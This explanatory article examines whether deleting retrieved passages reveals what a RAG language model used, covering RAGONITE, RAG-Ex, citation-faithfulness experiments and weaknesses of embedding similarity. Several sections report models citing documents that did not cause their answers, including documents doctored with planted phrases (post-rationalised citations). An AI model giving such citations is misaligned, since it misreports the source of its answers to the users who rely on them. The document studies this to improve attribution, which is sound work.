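# Does removing a retrieved passage show whether a language model used it?

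## How removing passages is used to explain an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from a document collection to a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it writes an answer. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into retrieval, augmentation and generation. For retrieval, the system cuts its documents into chunks in advance and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks that match. Augmentation usually means pasting those chunks into the prompt next to the question, and generation is the writing of the answer. RAG is appealing partly because operators can update the system's information by editing the document index, without retraining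 the model (*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, 2025).

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system as two functions. The retriever takes the question and the collection and returns a set of passages. The generator takes the question and that set and returns the answer. Because the generator receives the whole set at once, the user can't tell from the answer alone which passages mattered.

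Someone who asks a company wiki about a software setting, and gets back one sentence generated from ten passages, will want to know which passages the answer relied on. RAGONITE, a system presented by Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, removes passages and checks what happens to the answer. A simpler method is to pick the passage whose wording most resembles the answer, but they object that resemblance gives only a plausible explanation, not a causal one. A passage may state the same fact as the answer without having influenced it, because the model took the fact from a different passage or had already learned it in training.

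### Deleting a passage and answering again

The basic design is leave-one-out: remove one passage, keep everything else in the prompt the same, and do this for each passage in turn.

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Ostrey Bridge opened, and the retriever fetches two passages. Passage A gives the year: "The Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931." Passage B gives only background: "The Ostrey Bridge carries the coast road across the estuary. The county chose steel over stone to save money."

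With both passages in the prompt the model answers, "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931." This original answer is the reference for everything that follows. The operator now deletes passage A, leaves the question, the instructions and passage B as they were, and has the model answer again from scratch. Because models often pick their words partly at random, the operator may collect several new answers, here three. A similarity measure compares each of them with the original answer and returns a number, 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated text. Then passage A goes back in, passage B comes out, and the operator repeats the whole thing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented too):

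| Passage removed | New answers | Similarity to the original answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gives the year) | "The passages do not give the year." / "The opening year of the Ostrey Bridge is not stated." / "I cannot tell from this text." | 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931." / "It opened in 1931." / "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931." | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.02 |

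The last column is the text-change score. Write $a$ for the original answer, $m$ for the number of new answers per passage, and $a_{-i}^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th answer that the model generates without passage $i$. Then

$$\text{score}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{sim}\left(a,\, a_{-i}^{(j)}\right)$$

The three similarities average 0.40 for passage A, which leaves a score of 0.60, and 0.98 for passage B, which leaves 0.02. The user sees the passages ranked by score, with A first and B far behind.

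The formula always uses what the model originally wrote as the basis for comparison, not the correct answer, so the method applies equally well to wrong answers. If passage A had contained a misprint and the model had copied it, the score would still point to passage A, and the user would know where to look for the mistake.

### RAG-Ex and RAGONITE

*RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) presented an early framework of this kind, for question answering in English and German. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) combined this framework with a method for explaining the retriever and described the common procedure in four steps: decompose, perturb, generate and compare.

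To explain an answer, the framework first decomposes the prompt into sentences. The unit is therefore smaller than a passage, and the prompt includes the instruction and the user's question, so the question can itself come out as important. The framework then leaves out one sentence at a time, has the model generate one response to each shortened prompt, and compares that response with the original. It normalises the similarities and reverses them, so that the sentence whose absence changed the text most gets the greatest weight. This is the formula above with $m = 1$ and a rescaling at the end. (The retriever half works on words. It deletes a word from a document and measures how far the document's similarity to the question moves, and no answer is involved.)

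The public code for *RAG-Ex* offers six ways to alter a prompt. A user can leave out a sentence (leave-one-out), insert random words, replace named entities with random words, reorder a sentence, swap words for their antonyms, or swap words for their synonyms. The code also offers four ways to compare the outputs from the original and altered prompts, including a count of word edits and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings (how closely the vectors representing the two texts point in the same direction). The interface colours the input by importance on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, it shows scores above 0.85 in green and other scores above 0.75 in yellow.

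Sudhi and colleagues chose leave-one-out over the alternatives they tried because it gave "the most intuitive explanations". An explanation can seem intuitive because it matches what readers expect a model to rely on, even if it misdescribes what the model did. Intuitiveness therefore does not show that the scores are faithful, meaning that they agree with what actually produced the output. The 2025 paper calls the explanations "approximated" and acknowledges that they do not necessarily show how the model works.

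RAGONITE, presented at a conference in March 2025, works on larger units. It answers questions using company wikis, and its evidence consists of whole passages, lists, tables and single table rows, each with its page title, heading and neighbouring text attached. This avoids a problem with removing single sentences, which can leave a "this" or an "it" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to.

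The algorithm takes the question, the retrieved evidence, the original answer and a number of repetitions $m$. It first groups passages with near-identical content so that it removes duplicates together. For each group, it deletes those passages and generates $m$ new answers from the rest. It then embeds the original answer and each new one, putting the question in front of each to give the comparison context. The group's score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the new answers' embeddings and the original's. Finally, the algorithm converts the scores into percentages that sum to 100. A user who clicks "Explain" might see 67.32% of the answer attributed to a group of three passages, 15.13% to a group of two, and 0.28% to the passage at the bottom of the list.

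Saha Roy and colleagues describe removing a piece of evidence as "a definitive way" of telling how much it contributed to an answer. If the answer does not change much, they reason, the evidence is unlikely to have played a major role, "and vice versa". A large change therefore counts as evidence that the model used the passage, and a small change counts as evidence that the passage did little. Users rely on the second inference whenever they skip the passages at the bottom of the ranking.

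### Why text alone is enough

The method's main attraction is how little it requires. Other ways of tracing an answer to its sources use the model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). IBM's *MExGen for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a worked example for a software toolkit, scores five retrieved documents by how probable the original response remains when the prompt changes. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) removes retrieved chunks one at a time, as RAGONITE does, but scores each removal by how much the log-likelihood of the correct answer and the number of exact matches fall. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed for such calculations.

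Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that when developers call Claude models through its compatibility layer for OpenAI's software, requests for log-probabilities are ignored and the response field for them is always empty. Microsoft's documentation covering OpenAI's o3 models lists log-probabilities among the parameters that the reasoning models do not support. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor reproduces a similar error message for the GPT-5 series. Security may be one reason for these restrictions, as *PromptExp* (2024) mentions attacks that extract data from a model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities.

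Anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can compute a text-change score. Saha Roy and colleagues list this first among the differences between RAGONITE and ContextCite, a contemporary method. ContextCite needs exact likelihoods, so they say it works only on models with open weights. For the same reason, *PromptExp* includes a variant that compares the embeddings of two outputs. The approach is still in use. One of the comparison methods in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) sends each altered prompt to the provider for a new completion and measures how well that completion preserves the sentence being explained.

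To explain one answer using $k$ passages and $m$ repetitions, the model has to write $k \times m$ more answers. RAGONITE retrieves ten pieces of evidence and generates up to ten extra answers per question, which seems to leave room for only one new answer per deletion, although the algorithm allows for more. Even so, its developers switched from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for this part. The delay is small because the deletions are independent and can run in parallel. The answer takes about one second and the explanation about two.

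The result is also easy to explain to a non-specialist, and the claims made from it tend to be strong. FusionRAG-Ex's public demonstration, *Compare Retrievers Side-by-Side*, offers to show which parts of the retrieved text "drove that answer". In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) delete parts of a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and their relations from which their system builds the prompt text. They infer that a component plays a critical role if removing it significantly alters the outcome.

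One of their examples shows how much that step can matter. The model had to classify a newborn's condition from four options and chose "an association". When the researchers deleted the term "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" from the path, the model switched to "a sequence". It also switched when they deleted only the relation linking that term to the next one, oligohydramnios. But when they deleted both the relation and oligohydramnios, the model went back to "an association". The message shown to the user names the hypertension term as the most important condition for answering the question. That may be correct, but a larger deletion undid the effect of a smaller one, which is odd if the size of the change measures how much the model relied on the missing piece. With only one reported answer per deletion, it is also hard to rule out chance.

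### The inference in four premises

If removing passage A changes the answer and removing passage B does not, a user has to make four assumptions to conclude that the model used A and that B did not matter.

1. Use shows itself as dependence under removal. Dependence here means that the content of the answer would have been different, or much less probable, without the passage. If the model used passage A to answer the question about the bridge, then taking A away must make a difference, and if it did not use passage B, taking B away must make none.

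2. The similarity measure captures the change that matters. "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1913" shares every word but one with the original answer and gives the wrong year. "It opened in 1931" drops the name of the bridge and gives the right one. A good measure for this purpose would put the first far from the original and the second close to it.

3. The observed change is due to the removal. A model that answers the same question twice from the same prompt may word its answer differently the second time. Some of the 0.60 for passage A, and perhaps all of the 0.02 for passage B, could be variation that would have appeared with both passages still in place.

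4. No other source hides or inflates the effect. If a third passage also gave 1931, the model could fall back on it when A disappeared, and A would score close to zero. The model's own memory can do the same. In IBM's example the question is which state of the contiguous USA is the coldest, and all five retrieved documents are about Alaska. The model answers "Alaska", wrongly, with the documents in the prompt, and it gives the same wrong answer with none of them. Inflation is possible as well. Suppose that passage A spoke only of "the estuary crossing" and passage B explained that this was the Ostrey Bridge. Deleting B could then cost the model the year, and B would get a high score for a date it does not contain.

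## What it means for a model to use a passage

The question of whether a model used a passage can mean any of five things, and a passage may count as used in one sense but not in another. Testing for use by removing the passage treats "the model used this passage" and "the answer depends on this passage" as the same claim, which is close enough in conversation but overlooks these differences.

The simplest sense is support, which means that the passage states or entails the answer, whether or not it influenced the model. Passage A from the bridge example supports the sentence "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931", and would support it equally well if a person had written the sentence. Anyone can check for support by comparing the two texts, without using a model.

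The first premise is about dependence, which involves the model. If the answer depends on a passage, that passage is necessary for the answer, but only given the rest of the prompt. If a second passage gave the same date, the year in the answer might no longer depend on passage A.

To test whether a passage is sufficient, the operator reverses leave-one-out by removing every other passage and checking whether the model still gives the answer. A passage can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if A mentions only "the estuary crossing", the model also needs B. A passage can also pass this test because the model has already learned the answer. In IBM's example, the model answered "Alaska" with no documents in the prompt, so it would presumably have given the same answer with any one of them. A fair test therefore has to compare the model's answer when given the single passage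 with its answer when given none.

The provenance of a claim is its source, either the retrieved passages or what the model learned in training. One sentence can contain claims from both. In "The Ostrey Bridge is a steel bridge that opened in 1931", the claim that the bridge is steel may come from passage B and the year from training.

The remaining sense of use is participation in the model's internal computation, meaning that activity stemming from the passage helped produce the answer. Every passage in the prompt participates in a weak sense, because the model processes the whole prompt. A narrower, more useful definition requires that information from the passage reached the part of the computation that produced the claim, and nobody can tell from the text whether it did.

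Researchers had already used "attribution" to mean both support for an output and influence on the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the two meanings separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution points to a source that backs up the output by containing the same words, paraphrasing it or entailing it. It doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same output from a different model. A contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the model.

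The formal definition of contributive attribution covers training documents, not retrieved passages. It compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except a single document, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how important that document was to the output. Making the same comparison with a passage removed from the prompt, rather than a document removed from the training data, comes very close to testing for dependence. Worledge and colleagues also warn that methods for tracing influence can flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the output, so a source can contribute to an output without corroborating it.

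### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Finding the year 1931 in passage A shows that the passage supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on it. A user who clicks "Explain" and sees passage A at the top of the list will probably open it, find the year, and conclude that the explanation is right.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term "plausibility" for the quality that satisfied this user, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. They think this may be the worst combination of plausibility and faithfulness, since the judge has no reason to doubt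 the explanation.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, because people who understood the model well enough to rate its explanations would not need the explanations. They also exclude human-labelled correct answers, because a method should be able to explain the model's mistakes, and a label only records the answer the model should have given.

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model decided. More recently, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues,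 2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanations of its own output persuasive even when the output was incorrect.

### Four cases

A passage can count as used under some of the five notions but not others, even in fairly ordinary situations. The table applies the notions to four invented variations on the bridge question. In each variation, the model gives the year as 1931, and the entries concern that claim unless otherwise noted.

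| Case | Support | Dependence | Sufficiency | Provenance | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage agrees with what the model would say anyway | Yes | No | Yes, but an empty prompt does as well | Unclear | Possible |
| The passage changes only the wording | No | No | No | Elsewhere | Yes, in the wording |
| The passage provokes a correction | No | Only the correction depends on it | No | Elsewhere | Yes |
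| The model adds a citation after settling the answer | Yes | No | Yes, but an empty prompt does as well | The model's memory | Only in the citation |

In the agreeing case, the model learned the year in training and passage A repeats it. The answer stays the same when A is deleted. With A present, the model may have copied the year from A, recalled it, or done some of both.

For the wording case, suppose the retriever adds a tourist leaflet that says the bridge "welcomes" visitors but gives no date. The model writes "The Ostrey Bridge welcomed its first traffic in 1931" with the leaflet and "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931" without it. The leaflet affected the output, but it doesn't explain why the model gave 1931.

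In the correction case, the model receives passage A and a passage that misprints the year as 1913. It answers, "The bridge opened in 1931; one passage gives 1913, which appears to be an error." Deleting the misprinted passage removes the second half of the sentence but doesn't change the year. The model must have processed that passage to object to it. But *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) counts information as influential only if the model gives the answer it points to and rarely gives that answer without it. By this definition, neither the misprinted passage nor the agreeing one is influential.

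A text-change score would be close to zero in the first and last rows, if the comparison excludes citation markers. It would be above zero in the two middle rows, although the year doesn't depend on the passage in either one. The case in the last row is the hardest to spot from outside, because the answer is correct and the cited passage supports it.

### Correct citations that misreport the source

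Some systems write the answer first and then search for a document that matches it, so the citation cannot reflect how the answer came about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model is given the documents and writes its citations along with the answer.

They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the document was retrieved, it supports the claim, and it had a causal effect on the claim. To show why support is not enough, they give the example of a model that states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output is the same whether the model took the fact from the document or already knew it and looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation.

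The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer with citations. The researchers took 1,444 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each. Under Cohere's prompt, the model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations and another with them.

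The researchers took a phrase with a citation from each answer, typically about four tokens long, and appended it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they ran the question again. One question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as a source for the answer, along with the two it had cited before.

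The researchers used three kinds of doctored document. They discarded every case in which the new answer did not contain the original phrase, because they could no longer compare the citations.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the doctored document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Predicted relevant, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
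| Already cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from 273 out of 476 doctored documents of one kind, in one model, after the researchers had dropped about a third of the cases. As a share of all 702 questions, 273 is 39%. The 57% figure has been repeated without these limits. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for instance, gives it as a share of the citations in current systems.

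A hit also does not show that the original citation was unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations stayed in place, and the model may well have relied on both documents. The experiment does show that a few matching words can be enough to get a document cited. This is a reason to doubt citations as evidence of use, but the experiment does not measure what proportion of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

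Wallat and colleagues also ran something close to a sufficiency test. To check that the doctored documents didn't really contain the claim, they took the cases in which the model had cited one and gave it that document alone. In the relevant-but-uncited group, the phrase came back in 57 of 273 cases. When they gave the model only the documents it had originally cited, the phrase came back in 111 of 273, so a citation was a poor guide to sufficiency here. They had expected the first number to be near zero and the second to be higher than 111. In some of the 57 cases, the model may have answered from memory or taken the planted phrase as a hint. To explain the second number, the researchers mention that generated text is generally unstable and that some original citations may have been unfaithful.

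Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a lower rate when they reproduced the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a far smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. On NaturalQuestions, the citation moved to the altered passage in 52 of 371 cases (14.0%). On three other question sets, the rates were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%.

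Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases that Wallat and colleagues would have discarded. They found that the copied words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so their reappearance doesn't show whether the planting had an effect. Their control was the original prompt, without the four planted words. They had the model always choose its most probable next token, so it gives the same answer each time it receives that prompt. The planted words therefore caused the whole 14.0%. Each sentence had room for only one citation, so the doctored passage also had to displace the original one, which is stronger evidence than an extra citation next to two good ones.

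Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise another explanation for these results. A model told to answer from the passages might cite the doctored passage because it is following that instruction, since the passage now contains at least part of the sentence. They did not check their cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits, so the 14.0% is best read as the rate at which citations follow copied words.

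### Whether removal settles the question

On one view, whatever happens inside the model, "using a passage" can only mean to a user that the model behaves differently when the passage is removed. *The Deterministic Horizon* defends this view with the example of an assistant that makes regulatory determinations. If the assistant cites paragraph 7 of a document, the citation is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the determination. It is not enough for the model to have attended to the paragraph.

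There are good reasons to define use as dependence. Users can remove a passage themselves, and the result bears on decisions. If a publisher withdraws a document, for example, people who relied on the assistant need to know whether its determination still stands. Zhou and colleagues, whose definition measures "dependence, not internal reliance", add that dependence determines whether a model's agreement with a user counts as evidence. When a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, the user has a second opinion only if the model would have given that answer anyway. Otherwise, the model is just repeating the suggestion.

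The opposing view is that a model can use a passage even when removing it wouldn't change the answer. If two passages both give the year 1931, removing either one leaves the answer the same, so the removal test counts neither as used, even though the model may have taken the year from one or both. Outcomes with several sufficient causes are a long-standing problem for theories of causation. Someone asking whether a confidential file contributed to an answer would still care if it did, even if a second copy could have produced the same answer.

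Wallat and colleagues allow for this possibility. They write that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful model should either make a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or its own memory. In the second case, the text does not change. They did not test this condition because doing so would require a better view of the model's internals than current techniques provide.

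Van Dort and Heuss (2026) hold in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that input and output alone cannot reveal whether a citation is faithful. They ran each question through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied selected internal values from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured how much this shifted the model toward opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence.

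One result from van Dort and Heuss shows what participation can look like. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" had the same wording in both runs, but they could restore or break the citation by swapping the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question. Those values depended on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. The values at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide to cite by a shortcut, matching names between the document and the question, alongside the process that produces the answer.

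The study suggests this but does not establish it, because it did not map the process that produces the answer and so could not check how far the two overlap. It used a single small model and mostly one document at a time. It also examined the decision to cite, so it doesn't show that a passage can shape an answer even when removing it leaves the answer unchanged. The case for that possibility rests mainly on logic, since different processes can produce the same words.

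Activation patching is a kind of removal experiment, because it changes a model's internal activations and measures the effect on the output. The two camps agree that a model uses a passage if the passage makes a difference, but they disagree about where to intervene. Removing a source is the right experiment for a user who wants to know whether an answer would survive without it, but not for one who wants to know where the answer came from. A low score on a removal test doesn't show that the model ignored the passage.

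### What a text-change score could measure

The text-change score compares the original answer with the new answers. It does not use the passage's text, so it cannot measure support. It also cannot measure sufficiency, because that requires keeping one passage and deleting the rest.

Deleting a passage can't establish provenance, for a different reason. In the estuary example, B gets a high score for a date that came from A. Deletion can show participation if it reliably changes the answer, because the passage then had some effect on the computation. An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the passage had an effect.

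Dependence is the remaining sense of "use", and it is the natural candidate because its definition describes the same experiment. But ranking passages by score requires more assumptions than deleting a single passage. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, explanations that give each part of the input its own weight assume that some parts matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They report this as a working assumption of the field but don't endorse it. Passages A and B in the estuary example violate this assumption.

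Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the assumption behind removal tests fails for language models generally, as does the related assumption that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only through similar reasoning. Models can still predict a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed one, and a missing comma can change a prediction. They are writing about explanations that models give of themselves, but their objection is to tests that delete parts of the input, which include text-change scores. Abandoning removal altogether seems too strong a response. If a prediction stays the same after a word is deleted, it didn't depend on that word in that input, which is worth knowing. The mistake is to read that result as a description of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and inputs a method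 is faithful enough to be useful.

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by erasing the parts of the input it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. For a leave-one-out score, this test is less helpful than it seems because it largely repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. A good result would therefore be expected and add little evidence that the explanation is faithful.

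Whether a source contributed also depends on how the content of the answer changes when the source is removed. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer no longer establishes the original claim. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the claim is the same in other units. A text-change score measures dependence only if it is higher for the first answer than for the second.

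## Measuring how much the answer changed

Suppose that when the operator deletes passage A from the bridge example, the model guesses a year and writes "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1938" instead of reporting that the year is missing. When the operator deletes passage B, which gives only background, the model writes "It opened to traffic in 1931." The first deletion made the answer wrong, while the second only changed its wording. An embedding model could nevertheless place the wrong answer closer to the original, "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931." If the similarities were 0.97 and 0.88 (invented values), subtracting each from 1 would give passage A a score of 0.03 and passage B a score of 0.12. The user would conclude that the background passage mattered four times as much as the passage with the year.

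Real embedding models produce reversals like this. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Human raters gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96. A widely used model, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The text-change score would therefore be 0.18 for the same claim and 0.06 for the opposite claim. Eight of the nine models tested scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

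### Five ways to compare two answers

The simplest method is to count shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either. The 1938 answer shares five words out of seven with the original, so its similarity is 0.71 and its score is 0.29. The reworded answer shares only "opened", "in" and "1931", three words out of nine, so its score is 0.67. These scores put the passages in the wrong order because counting words gives "1931" the same weight as "the" and gives no credit for synonyms.

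Sentence embeddings handle synonyms better. The comparison takes the cosine of the angle between the two answers' vectors, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

An embedding model represents the whole answer as a single vector, with no part set aside for the fact the user asked about. According to Cao, the usual benchmarks for these models lean towards retrieval, classification and clustering, where the topic matters most. The 1931 and 1938 answers share a topic, the opening of the same bridge.

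BERTScore compares answers token by token. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, give the calculation. A language model assigns a vector to every token, each token in the first answer is paired with the most similar token in the second, and the score is the average of those similarities. Without the optional extra weight for rare words, this is

$$\operatorname{BERTScore}(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos\left(h_i, \hat{h}_j\right)$$

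where $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_j$ are the token vectors of the two answers and $n$ is the number of tokens in the first. If the bridge answer has six tokens, five match perfectly, and the two years have a similarity of 0.82 (also invented), the result is $(5 + 0.82)/6 = 0.97$. In an answer of sixty tokens, the same wrong year would leave the score at 0.997.

Two-way entailment compares what the answers claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text follows from another, and the operator runs it in both directions. If each answer follows from the other, they make the same claim. The 1938 answer fails this test, and the reworded answer passes if the model correctly interprets "it" as the bridge. Checking one direction isn't enough, because "The bridge opened in the 1930s" follows from the original answer but omits the exact year. But a yes-or-no check in both directions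 doesn't measure the size of the change, so a missing minor detail counts as much as a wrong date.

The operator can also use another language model to judge whether the two answers match. Saha Roy and colleagues use this kind of judge to evaluate RAGONITE, though not to produce its explanations. They have GPT-4o compare each answer with a human-written one and give it 1 if it contains all the information, 0.5 if it contains some and 0 if it contains none. They instruct it to look for equivalent meaning, not matching strings. A three-point grade is coarse and the judge can make mistakes, but it is given the question and can use it to detect that the year matters.

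The measures treat the two bridge answers as follows:

| Passage removed | New answer | Embedding score (invented) | Word-overlap score | Two-way entailment | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gives the year) | "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1938." | 0.03 | 0.29 | Fails | Different |
| B | "It opened to traffic in 1931." | 0.12 | 0.67 | Holds, if "it" is the bridge | Same |

### Do the measures agree with each other?

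In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe MExGen, the framework behind IBM's "Alaska" example. They compared several "scalarizers", their term for functions that turn output text into a number. These included embedding cosine, BERTScore, an entailment score, and BARTScore, which is the probability that a separate model would write the original answer given the new one as input. When the model's probabilities were available, they also used the log-probability of the original output.

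The researchers perturbed parts of the input, scored each part's importance with each measure of how much the output changed, and correlated the resulting rankings. They tested news summaries by DistilBart and answers by Flan-T5-Large to questions about a short text. Embedding cosine and BERTScore ranked the input similarly. BERTScore and a measure similar to BARTScore had a rank correlation of 0.75 on the summaries and 0.83 on the questions. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from all the others. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore produced the rankings closest to them.

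This is a reason for an operator who can't get probabilities to try BERTScore. It doesn't show that BERTScore is faithful, because two measures that are both insensitive to a changed year will agree. The researchers also deleted the top-ranked parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. A ranking generally did best when they measured the change with the same scalarizer that had produced the ranking, so the choice of measure affects the test as well as the explanation. The models were small and old by current standards (DistilBart has 306 million parameters).

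In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more participants thought the BERTScore explanations better showed how the model had produced its summary than thought the log-probability explanations did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that the survey measures perception and not necessarily fidelity, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms the result is about plausibility.

### Negation, numbers and new wording

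The polar bear sentence could be an unlucky case. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on more than 13,000 sentences. Each sentence came with a paraphrase and an altered version that kept most of the wording but contradicted the original. The table shows how often the altered version scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did.

| How the altered version differs | Altered version at least as close |
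|---|---|
| A word becomes its opposite | 31.0% |
| The sentence is negated | 29.2% |
| Two participants swap roles ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| A detail is missing | 10.3% |
| A broader term replaces a specific one | 8.7% |

None of these edits replaces one name with another, as happens when an answer switches to a different bridge. The role swap comes closest.

The models were right in most cases, but their accuracy depended on how much of the original wording the paraphrases kept. In one of the two datasets, the average word similarity between paraphrase and original was 0.9. In the other, which ChatGPT had written, it was 0.4. On a combined accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the popular model all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.90 on the first dataset and 0.69 on the second. Cao found a similar pattern. When human raters considered two sentences very similar, the models placed the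 original closer to the other sentence than to its own negation in 77% of cases. When the raters considered the two sentences only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in 52% of cases.

Small changes are harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence of more than forty words about grants for Fulbright scholars. It reports a cosine of 0.96 when "may be available" becomes "may very well be available", and 0.98 when the sentence is negated.

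Frias (2026) offers an explanation for these results in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Writers usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's examples, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Across nine embedding configurations and 20 original sentences, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did in all 180 comparisons.

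Frias briefly treated this result as a headline finding, then withdrew that reading because the comparison did not separate changes in meaning from changes in wording. When reversals and paraphrases had the same overlap, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest models separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random reversal above a random paraphrase, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The better models' embeddings therefore reflect the difference in meaning, but a large change in wording can hide it. The corpora had only ten pairs per condition and a single annotator, so the exact figures may not hold for other texts.

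Both situations can occur in leave-one-out. If a model always answers "The [name] Bridge opened in [year]", only the year will change, and its text-change scores will be comparable. A model that writes freely may change a single digit after one deletion and reword the whole sentence after another. This is the mismatched comparison, in which the embeddings put the pairs in the wrong order every time. The rewording counts as a large change even though the claim is the same, so a passage with no bearing on the answer rises in the ranking.

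### Changed numbers

Years are hard to compare using embeddings. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. A model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Accuracy averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing. For four-digit integers, such as years, it was 50.0%.

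This task is harder than noticing that two years differ, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to the bridge example. They put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare the embeddings of sentences with neighbouring numbers. The similarities clustered close to 1, unlike those of the same numbers without the sentence. The embeddings mostly reflected the words that the sentences shared.

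BERTScore has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues found that "a 2% revenue increase" and "a 20% revenue increase" received a similarity score of 0.97. A change from 4% to 40% scored higher (0.976) than a change from 3.56% to 4% (0.964). They attribute this to how language models split numbers into pieces, and to a matching step that can pair "4" with "40" because they share a digit.

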